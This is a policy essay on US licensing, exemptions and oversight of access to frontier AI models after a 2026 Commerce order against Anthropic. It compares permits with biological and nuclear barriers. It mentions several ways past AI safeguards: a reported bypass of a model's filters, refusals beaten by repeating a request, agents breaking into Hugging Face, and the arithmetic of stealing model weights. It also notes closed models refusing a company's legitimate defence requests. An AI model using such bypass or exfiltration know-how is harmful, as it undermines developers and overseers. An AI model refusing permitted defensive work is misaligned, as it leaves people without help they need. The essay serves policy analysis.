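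The programme is fast partly because it is small. The FDA handled about 600 emergency requests a year in that period, fewer than Commerce received in a typical week of the steel process. When requests jumped during the pandemic, the agency stopped relying on individual decisions. In late March 2020 it began allowing plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients case by case, and by early April it had started a single national programme for the treatment, according to *Convalescent Plasma Use in the United States was inversely correlated with COVID-19*. On 23 August it issued an emergency authorisation that allowed still wider use.

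The FDA's centre for biological treatments received 141 emergency requests for new single-patient treatments in fiscal 2019, 6,292 in fiscal 2020 and 216 the year after, according to its *CBER Expanded Access Submission Receipt Reports*. Most of the extra requests were very likely for plasma. The FDA replaced these individual requests with a general arrangement within about two weeks, while the Commerce Department took years to publish its general exclusions for steel and aluminium.

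Because it moved so fast, the national programme had no comparison group of patients who did not get plasma, so it could not show reliably whether the treatment worked. In 2021 a large randomised British trial, RECOVERY, found that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. To avoid the same problem, an authority that exempts many users of an AI model should collect enough information, such as how many flaws those users found and fixed, to tell whether the exemption is doing any good.

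### The trusted partners of June 2026

The exemption that Commerce granted on 26 June, two weeks after its order against Anthropic, combined several of these routes. Officials approved a list of organisations in advance, but through a letter about one company's model rather than a standing programme.

The letter restored access efficiently because officials could clear more than 100 organisations with one decision, without needing complete criteria for which customers were safe.

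The letter was much less useful to organisations outside the list. Published accounts of it mention no criteria for joining the list. The closest thing to a criterion is Anthropic's description of the recipients, quoted in Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Thousands of American hospitals, water companies and banks fit that description. Those left off the list couldn't tell whether officials had rejected them, run out of time or never heard of them.

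The letter also left out Fable 5, which had far more users. The customer that sued over the order, Legion LegalTech, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, so the exemption did not help it. A published exception might have helped such companies, for example one that let Anthropic rely on a customer's signed statement that only American citizens and permanent residents would use the model. Some customers would have lied or made mistakes, but many businesses could have regained access without an official reviewing them. Legion would still have had to keep its Canadian staff from using the model.

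No published evidence shows that officials chose the organisations because of donations or friendships. But nobody outside the government could run a test like the one on the China tariffs, because it requires the names of organisations that asked for access and did not get it. The requirement ended four days later, which limited the harm.

### Individual decisions or a general rule?

Individual exemptions are most useful when officials know too little to write a good rule. In June the government had just restricted this kind of product for the first time. A broad exception written in two weeks could easily have let in the wrong users, because foreign intelligence services would have read the conditions as carefully as hospitals would. By starting with a short list, officials could watch how a few known organisations used the model and write the rule later.

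Some cases are also too unusual for any rule to anticipate. Suppose a foreign company runs the control system of an American dam and finds signs of an intrusion. A sensible exception for American infrastructure operators would probably exclude the company, but an official who knew the facts might approve its access in an hour. If the authority couldn't make individual exceptions, it would have to either leave the dam exposed or write a rule loose enough to admit many other foreign companies.

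A company's ability to get an official's attention has little to do with its need for an exemption. Companies with lobbyists hear about exemptions early and know whom to call, while a rural hospital would struggle to pay for lobbying. Fotak and colleagues list members of Congress from both parties who intervened in the China tariff process for particular firms. They also describe a Tennessee grill maker that won several exemptions after spending $40,000 on lobbying, although its parts appeared to fail one of the official criteria. These cases don't prove that the lobbying worked.

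Unexplained exemptions also don't help the next applicant. If an authority says it exempted a water company because the company controlled its own network, named its analysts and kept logs, another water company can prepare the same evidence. If the authority publishes only the exempted company's name, the second company has to guess what evidence it needs, and its application will probably be worse and take longer to review.

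Exemptions can also weaken the pressure to fix a bad rule. The most influential companies are usually the first to get them, which leaves those companies with less reason to complain. They may even favor the rule, since it still burdens their competitors. This danger is greater for a permanent licensing law than for a short emergency order.

If a rule is still useful, exemptions undermine it when they let through the cases it was meant to stop, or when applicants with similar facts get different answers. A large number of exemptions is not enough to show that a rule has failed. The FDA grants nearly all the requests it receives for exemptions from its ban on selling unapproved drugs, but the ban still works because few patients are exempted and companies cannot market the drugs to everyone else. With encryption, the exception came to cover most of what the rule restricted, which was a good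 result because the rule no longer protected much.

### Safeguards

An authority should publish its criteria before it grants the first exemption or, in an emergency, as soon as it can afterwards. The FDA's four conditions fit on one slide and still leave room for judgement. For a restricted AI model, the conditions might be that the applicant is responsible for the systems it will test, that other people depend on those systems, and that the applicant can name its users and keep logs.

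Officials should also write down their reasons for both approvals and refusals. They could publish a short entry for each decision that gives the type of applicant, the work it wants to do, the grounds for the decision and how long it applies. The names of approved organisations may need to stay secret for a while, because a criminal could use them to look for a weakly protected account. An Inspector General could see the full list in the meantime.

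Favouritism would be easier to detect if reviewers recorded in the case file each time a politician, lobbyist or senior official asked about a case. Recording honest enquiries would do no harm. Researchers should also get data on refusals once secrecy is no longer necessary. They could study exemptions from the China tariffs only because the government had published the requests, along with both approvals and refusals. Publication did not prevent the apparent favouritism in that process, so someone outside the deciding office also needs the power to reopen a case.

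Every individual exemption should have an expiry date. The China tariff exemptions lasted a year, which made officials recheck whether the reason for them still held. But renewals add work, and a hundred one-year exemptions soon require a hundred extra reviews a year. The authority can reduce that work by renewing exemptions automatically when the holder's logs are clean and its circumstances have not changed. It should also warn holders well in advance if it plans to end an exemption that their security depends on.

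Applicants should be able to correct a form without starting again. The US Commerce Department rejected 19,000 requests for exemption from steel and aluminium tariffs because of errors and omissions. A better form would probably have caught many of these before the company submitted it. A hospital that needs emergency API access could ask by telephone and send its documents within 15 working days, as doctors do when they need an unapproved drug in an emergency.

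The law should set a point at which repeated exemptions become a general rule. Once the authority has granted, say, 25 exemptions on similar facts, the law could give it 90 days to publish a licence exception for that class or explain why the cases still need individual review. Some will still need review, for instance because the applicants' identities are hard to check. But if officials have approved 25 hospitals in a row on the same evidence, the next hospital should be able to register, accept the standard conditions and start work.

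## Who makes the decision, and who can overturn it?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued all three of the June letters to Anthropic: the order, the partial exemption and the withdrawal. Four departments have a say in an ordinary export licence. They settle disagreements under written rules, and any of them can take a dispute as far as the President. Decisions about AI models have no comparable process. Several federal bodies influence them, and it is often unclear which has final authority.

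### How departments settle a dispute over a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refers an application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS's *Part 750*, the chapter of the export rules on processing applications, lets each department review any application or tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types. A department that wants BIS to refuse a licence must give reasons and cite the law it relies on. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee and can rise through three more stages.

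| Stage | Who decides | How | Time to decide | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a civil servant | Alone, after hearing the departments | 14 days | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The secretaries of the same four departments | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
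| President | The President | Alone | No limit | No further stage |

These stages take up to 51 days, which is all the time left under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) 90-day limit after the first reviews. But the limit only requires officials to decide the case or send it to the President, who has no deadline. Earlier stages can also run over. The rules give the committee's chair 14 days, but BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page says decisions are made within 14 days "on average".

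Only a department can appeal. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones. That discourages departments from appealing minor cases. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, writes in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee* that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the committee, that departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions to the Advisory Committee, and that cases rarely went further. In fiscal 2023 the committee had 614 cases, or 1.6% of applications. At Kim's rates, departments would have appealed roughly 30 to 60 of them.

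The chair works for Commerce but is supposed to be neutral. A Commerce Department order on the committees requires someone else to represent the department's view. Kim compares the role to a judge's and rejects the complaint that chairs routinely ignored the Defense Department. But she is defending her own record, and outsiders can't check her account because the discussions are secret.

### Who votes, and who breaks a tie

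In *Administration of Export Controls*, President Clinton (1995) gave five agencies a vote. One of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999, so the remaining four can tie. If they tie at the Advisory Committee, Kim explains, the decision of the Operating Committee's chair, a civil servant, stands. Overturning it therefore takes three of the four departments.

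The licensing rules don't cover a tie among the four secretaries on the Review Board. Under BIS's rule for a separate committee that reviews foreign end users, a matter moves up a level if there is no majority by the deadline. Applied to the Review Board, that rule would send a tied case to the President.

Intelligence officials can attend these meetings but cannot vote. The NSA therefore has no vote of its own, but it is part of the Defense Department and can influence a licence through that department's vote.

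The Operating Committee might decide an application for an AI model by majority vote. Since 2018 the U.S. Code has let it do so for matters relating to "emerging or foundational technology". Lutnick relied partly on a power over such technology in June, so if Anthropic had applied for a licence for Fable 5, the departments could have voted on it at the first stage. McCormick's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed making the vote compulsory and extending it to matters relating to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo. The chair would decide only when there was no majority. The proposal has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 44 to 0 in April for a bill by McCormick on the same subject.

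However, this procedure starts with a licence application. Lutnick's June letter created the requirement to apply, and the head of BIS later said the letter had no interagency review. The other three departments therefore had no formal vote on the decision that shut down the models. They would have had one only if Anthropic had applied and waited.

The procedure also does little to restrain White House policy. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. A department that objected could have appealed, but the final appeal would have gone to the President, whose administration had made the policy.

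### Who has a say over AI models

At least six federal bodies influenced access to frontier models in 2026 or prepared to do so. Most have much less formal power than news coverage suggests.

| Body | What it may formally decide | What is only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Whether an export needs a licence, and whether to grant one | Amazon brought it the warning about Fable 5 |
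| NSA | Which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409 | Its director described Mythos's hacking ability to a senator |
| Treasury | Financial sanctions | Amazon's chief executive brought the same warning to its Secretary |
| White House offices | How to run the voluntary review | They blocked wider access to Mythos and limited the NSA's own access |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | How to test models that developers submit | Its staff now report informally to a White House office |
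| Super Intelligence Force | What to recommend to the President | Nothing specific so far |

Commerce has the strongest power because it can create a licence requirement with a single letter. The NSA can bring a model into the review but can't delay its release. Treasury's power is broader than Commerce's in one respect, since the law behind its sanctions covers dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. But that law targets foreign persons and their assets, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

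The NSA may have influenced the June order, but the evidence is thin. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, reportedly told Senator Mark Warner in a private briefing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Warner repeated this on 11 June, the day before the order. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* calls the story the most cited explanation for the government's haste. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out that the story concerned an authorised test, and the NSA has not confirmed the story. Warner used it to argue for faster testing before release.

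The White House has acted as if it could veto customers. In April it rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Around 50 organisations had access at the time. Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. No published account identifies a law that let them refuse. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, but it is unclear whether the White House had agreed.

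The reported reason for turning companies away matters as much as the officials' lack of legal power. A licensing office is supposed to judge whether an applicant is dangerous. Here, officials may have turned away companies, including some that wanted to repair their own software, because the government wanted to secure capacity for itself. Under a statute with written criteria, they would have had to defend that reason openly or reserve capacity another way, such as by contract.

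President Trump's Super Intelligence Force could change the arrangement. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press. Clayton already has an advisory role in export policy but no vote on a licence. *Administration of export controls*, in the U.S. Code, lists his office among those the President relies on, alongside Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. No published account says that the force can approve or block a model while it prepares its recommendations.

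Congress can't vote on individual licences either. It can demand records, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did with the chip approvals, or change the law. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If Trump vetoed a licensing law, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

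### What unclear authority did

Federal agencies were among the first to be held up. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June, before the Commerce order, that agency technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get the model and use it on their networks. They also had conflicting signals, since the Pentagon had classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the NSA was already using Mythos. A cautious official in that position will usually wait for instructions, leaving flaws in the agency's systems unfixed.

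Two weeks later, parts of the NSA, which has to judge how dangerous leading models are, lost access to the newer model, Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the loss to the White House. It isn't clear whether those limits were separate from the Commerce order, which had already led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from its customers. Some American companies in Project Glasswing kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, according to International Business Times UK.

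The warning that led to the order also took an irregular route. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took his researchers' concerns about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Fortune report relayed by International Business Times UK. TechSpot says Amazon reported the problem to Commerce. Both accounts could be right, but neither mentions CAISI, the government's testing centre.

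A government should want companies to report flaws like this one, and Amazon's researchers may have been sincere. But Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells its models and competes with it. A small security firm with the same finding could hardly have got a meeting with a cabinet secretary. If the government had a published channel for such reports, officials could log the warning, note the sender's interests, have testers reproduce the bypass and get the developer's response. In an emergency they could do all this in a day or two, which is still more time than Anthropic was given.

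Personal contact may also have helped Anthropic. After meeting Dario Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump told Axios on 21 June that he no longer saw Amodei as a national security threat. Lutnick sent the partial exemption five days later. The timing doesn't prove that the meeting made a difference, but most developers never meet the President and would have had to rely on the formal routes.

### The testing centre

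CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The FDA charges a drug company more than $4 million to review an application with clinical data, so the centre's budget would pay for about two such reviews.

The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. Other staff have also left. Meanwhile, the centre's work has become harder because many models now operate as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person guiding each step. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely they act. A test that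 checks only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The office might also exaggerate a danger to punish a company it disliked. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would struggle to notice either.

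Others think working closely with the President's staff could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The June episode gives this view some support. Commerce restricted Fable 5 even though, according to Anthropic, the centre thought well of the model's safeguards. If that is right, the centre's testers could reach their own view but lacked the influence to change their department's decision.

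The centre could have both independence and access to senior officials, however. Congress could require the decision-maker to receive the centre's findings before restricting a model and to answer them in writing. It could also give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation, with the dangerous details removed. An informal reporting line may give the centre more influence, but it provides none of these protections, and the next official can easily end it.

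### Appeals inside BIS

An applicant can speak in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but it can't appeal a refusal to a higher committee, because only departments can appeal the committee's decisions. Kim says that a company learns the decision but not the details of the discussion behind it.

The company has a separate way to contest a refusal. BIS must first send it a notice of intent to refuse, with the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific reasons. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, the company then has another 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS.

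The appeal therefore goes to the head of the office that refused the licence. He must give written reasons, but he can deny the applicant a hearing, and he only has to decide within "a reasonable time". The original decision stays in force unless he suspends it. BIS has no outside panel like the one that reviewed the hypothetical hospital's case.

This route would have been even less useful against the June order. Under the rules, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action can appeal, and that might have included Anthropic and perhaps its customers. But the Under Secretary would have had to reverse a decision by Lutnick, his superior, and the models would probably have stayed offline while he considered the appeal.

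### Going to court

People who object to a federal decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the evidence doesn't support. Most export control decisions can't be challenged this way, because section 4821(a) of the export statute exempts them from the Act's rules on judicial review, public notice and hearings. A challenger also can't win by showing that officials skipped a stage of the interagency procedure, because Clinton's order says it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

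Courts can still hear a claim that an official violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute. The second kind of claim is very hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected one from FedEx, which objected to penalties for carrying packages it did not know violated the export rules. The court said a challenger had to show that the agency had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition.

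That standard matters for AI because the dispute over the June order is mostly about how to read the word "export". A judge might think that using a model over a network is probably not an export and still uphold the order, because the statute doesn't clearly exclude it. Under BIS's rules, the government could also show the judge classified evidence in private, and the challenger would have no chance to answer it.

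Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. As a customer, it had suffered a concrete loss, which a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear the case.

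Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and it is unclear what became of the case. Withdrawing an order usually makes a lawsuit against it hard to continue, because federal courts decide only live disputes. Courts make an exception when the government stops doing something but could easily start again, and Legion could have argued that this applied because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement. Without a ruling, neither developers nor officials know whether a second order would survive a legal challenge. An official can repeatedly impose an order, collect concessions and withdraw it before a judge decides.

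### Free-speech limits on prior permission

The First Amendment gives challengers another argument, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland*. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, although the state admitted that they would have approved it. In 1965 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure gave film-makers too little protection. The Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech. Any restriction before the judge rules must be brief, and the ruling must come promptly.

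American export licensing would do badly under the *Freedman* rules because the applicant has to start the appeal, the President has no deadline, and the ordinary route to court is closed. The government would argue that *Freedman* doesn't apply, either because a model isn't speech or because the licence has nothing to do with the ideas the model expresses.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* shows how a court might rule on a licensing scheme for AI models. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that the President could take as long as he liked to decide an application, and that applicants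 couldn't get a court to review a refusal.

The *Bernstein* ruling is of limited use to AI developers. The full appeals court cancelled the panel's decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and Commerce relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the licensing system was lawful. The *Bernstein* judges also stressed that they were not treating all software as speech.

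Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program because programmers read source code to learn how a method works, while people learn little from reading a trillion numbers. A developer could reply that publishing weights is part of a scientific conversation, since researchers study, share and build on them. That argument is stronger for a university laboratory that publishes its model with a paper than for a company selling API access.

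A model's answers look much more like speech, since they are mostly words. Americans also have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people send in a card before the Post Office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. An access licence similarly makes a person ask the government before receiving something. But that law concerned political publications, while officials want to restrict Mythos 5 because of what its attack code can do to a computer. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida also declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, and the question is still open.

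The June order affected groups with different First Amendment claims. Foreign nationals outside the United States probably have none, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. Foreign nationals living in the country generally do have these rights. So do the Americans who lost access, although the government could say that Anthropic, not the order, had cut them off. The Harvard essay also notes that export law exempts widely distributed software, partly to protect free access to information. Anthropic could plausibly have argued that Fable 5 qualified.

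Courts would probably accept a narrow licensing law. Requiring a licence for a model version that writes working attack code mainly regulates what the tool does, and judges often defer to the government on national security. The Supreme Court also allows permit systems unrelated to content, such as those for large events in parks, without all the *Freedman* safeguards, as long as the law gives officials clear standards. A licence that depended on a model's political answers, as China's registration partly does, would almost certainly fail. A rule against explaining how to make a pathogen falls between these cases, because the danger comes from the information itself.

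Congress could write the safeguards into the law without predicting how judges will classify a model, which would also protect applicants if courts decided that the First Amendment required none. The American AI Security Act already sets a deadline for the government, though a refusal under it wouldn't need a judge's approval. The senators' idea of making officials go to court to block a release comes closer to *Freedman*. Because nobody can recall weights once they are published, the law could add a short automatic pause before publication while the judge considers the evidence.

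## How do permits differ from physical and technical barriers?

A permit requires an official or a company to decide on each applicant. A barrier is a physical or technical obstacle that works without such a decision. A fence, for example, keeps out everyone who can't get over it, including people with good reasons to come in. Many systems combine the two. The card reader on a laboratory door keeps out people without a card, but someone has to decide who gets one.

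| | Permit | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more user | Another review | Usually very little once the barrier exists |
| Telling good users from bad | Possible, if reviewers have sound evidence | Poor |
| Typical failure | Approving the wrong person, or delaying the right one | Somebody gets through, or the barrier breaks |
| Visibility of failure | Low until the holder does harm | High for a cut fence, low for a copied file |
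| Scope for favouritism | Wide | Narrow, except for whoever designs the barrier or holds a key |

The difference in staff time matters most when there are many users. An automatic filter can check millions of requests a day, while a licensing office needs roughly twice as many reviewer hours to handle twice as many applicants.

However, a filter blocks requests based on their content, with little information about who sent them. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese summary of work by the research firm RedMonk. The company instead used a Chinese open model, one whose weights are public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.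 On safety, it didn’t* identifies it as GLM-5.2. With an access licence, Hugging Face's security team could have used a less restricted closed model, but only if the team had applied before the attack.

A licensing official may also favor a party donor over a stranger, whereas a fence blocks both. But the fence's owner can open the gate for a friend, and a developer decides which requests its filters block.

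### Containment and permits in biology

According to Lab Manager, laboratories handle microbes at four biosafety levels, which combine working practices, equipment and building design. At level 1, staff work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that could send droplets into the air. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, so air flows from the corridor into the laboratory and not back out. FacilitiesNet's *Federal Publication Is a Primary Reference for Bio-Safety Standards*, which follows an older edition of the federal manual, also lists airflow alarms and exhaust filters. At level 4, researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

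A microbe has no fixed biosafety level, because the risk also depends on what people do with it and how much of it they use. The levels mainly protect against accidents, and a measure such as inward airflow does not stop a trained researcher from stealing a vial.

For that reason, the United States also requires permits. The Federal Select Agent Program covers pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. An organisation that wants to keep one must list the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the organisation must typically renew every three years. The FBI also searches official records on each person, and that check is valid for three years.

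At the end of 2024, 230 organisations and 8,902 people had approval. During the year the programme granted 4,210 personal approvals and barred 18 people, most of them because they were in the country illegally or had a serious criminal conviction. Four of the 18 appealed, and all lost. One refusal for every 234 approvals doesn't show whether the check is too lenient, since people who expect to fail may never apply. But the check looks for legal disqualifications, so someone with a clean record and bad intentions will pass it.

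The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are the best-known example of this weakness. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist with authorised access to the bacteria, had sent them. Congress introduced the personal checks after the attack, and Ivins went on working with dangerous pathogens under them for several years. He died before the government could try him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the permit system failed in the way that is hardest to prevent, because the attacker was an expert with a legitimate reason to have access.

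Barriers in biology have also failed without anyone noticing. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, used radiation to kill anthrax spores before sending them to laboratories that didn't need live ones. In May 2015 a private company found that spores from Dugway could still grow. The Army had been shipping live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories for more than a decade. The radiation had not always killed every spore, and the tests afterwards had missed the survivors. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Because laboratories don't need a permit for dead spores, the failure also meant that live anthrax was shipped outside the permit system.

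The programme's figures show a similar gap, because a permit system can only prepare people who know what they are handling. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, meaning that an agent had escaped its primary containment or that a worker had been exposed to it. None of the releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories, such as those that test hospital patients, sent in 190 of the reports and employed 876 of the 945 workers who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. These laboratories had not necessarily broken any rule, because a technician may learn what is in a patient's sample only after opening it.

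Permits can also take a long time, even in a small system. Of the 15 applications for new registrations that the programme considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years. It approved one that dated from 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, since an organisation can't pass the inspection until its laboratory meets the rules.

### Nuclear material

Governments license nuclear material as well, but much of the barrier to obtaining it is physical. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and raising that share to the roughly 90% in a typical weapon takes a large industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections on the assumption that a first bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms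 of uranium-235. A thief would therefore need kilograms of material that few sites in the world hold.

Operators can also track nuclear material by weighing and measuring it, sealing the containers and comparing the totals with their records, so a large theft shows up as a shortfall. Detectors at a gate or a border can pick up the radiation from plutonium. Enriched uranium is harder to detect, particularly behind lead.

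Fences, sensors, vaults and armed guards protect nuclear material by delaying an intruder until more guards arrive. An American company also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to possess the material, and must follow an approved security plan and check the backgrounds of workers who can reach the material. The licence requires the company to maintain its physical barriers, which still work if the licensing office has misjudged an employee.

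In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They reached the outer wall of the building that stores the country's highly enriched uranium and hammered on it. The Energy Department's inspector general found that important cameras had been out of order, and that guards who heard the hammering had mistaken it for maintenance work. Although several barriers had failed, the building's walls kept the activists out.

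Licensing of less dangerous material failed more completely. In 2007, GAO investigators set up a fake company and asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to own gauges that contain a little radioactive material and are used by builders to test soil and road surfaces. The commission issued the licence within 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators then altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them enough gauges to raise concern about a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The investigators had also applied to Maryland, but withdrew when an official there said he would visit the site.

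A road crew that needs a gauge every day can't keep it in a vault. The licence mattered most for this material because the physical barriers around it were weak, and an invented company passed the licensing check.

### The barriers around AI models

Frontier models have three main barriers. Safeguards limit what a model will do for any user, security measures protect the weights from theft, and the cost of hardware limits who could run a stolen or published copy.

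A developer that keeps control of its model can change the filters for every user in an evening, much faster than a laboratory can change its physical barriers. Safeguards on open models are much weaker. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open models. One, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

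Model weights are harder to guard than nuclear material. Stolen uranium leaves a measurable shortfall, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has the originals and may learn of the theft only when somebody uses or publishes the copy. The thief can also make many more identical copies. Weights emit no radiation that a detector could find at a border, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file.

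Biology is the closer comparison, because microbes multiply too. A thief can grow a large supply from one vial, and the laboratory may not notice that the vial is gone. But growing and storing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, and a careless thief may become infected, a risk that copying a file doesn't carry. A laboratory at biosafety level 3 or 4 also tries to let nothing out except treated waste and filtered air. A company that sells API access sends out its model's answers all day, so its barrier has to separate the dangerous answers from a vast number of harmless ones.

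The size of a model's weights gives the developer some protection against theft. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the developer limits traffic out of the servers that store the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about nine days, which gives security staff much more time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee who can plug a drive into those servers.

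Hardware is the part of AI most like enriched uranium, because advanced chips are scarce physical objects that few companies can make and data centres are hard to hide. This physical barrier does little to stop states, which Solicitors Journal counts among the attackers governments worry about most.

For open models, the barrier is lower because users can rent the hardware. Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, is too big to run locally, but using it costs about half as much as using Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to @IT. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

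### How permits and barriers depend on each other

Requiring a permit to hold a model's weights does little to limit access once the weights leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and said it would give the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on an internet forum, and anyone could download them. Meta may have vetted everyone except the leaker well, but after the leak its vetting no longer affected who could get the model.

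The number of permit holders therefore matters as well as their quality. If each approved organisation has a 1% chance a year of losing the weights, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 organisations does so is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The 1% is only an illustration, but the same calculation shows why a regulator should be far more willing to approve a hundred API users than a hundred holders of the weights. If an API account is stolen, the developer can close it.

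Good barriers also reduce the number of permits an authority has to issue. If the filters on the public version of a model are reliable, only people who need the unfiltered version have to apply, and reviewers can spend more time on each application. Licence conditions can support the barriers, for example by requiring a developer to limit traffic from its servers and let inspectors test the limit.

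A government may demand permits when it doubts a barrier, as one did in June because of the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials should first find out how far the barrier has failed. At Y-12, the cut fences were a serious warning, but the uranium was still behind a wall. Similarly, a narrow bypass of a model's filter is a reason to repair the filter, while a universal bypass would be a much better reason to suspend access.

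### How long the lead lasts

Permits and barriers around a closed model both lose much of their value once an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of ability. The American AI Security Act would allow a review of up to 60 days, about half of that gap.

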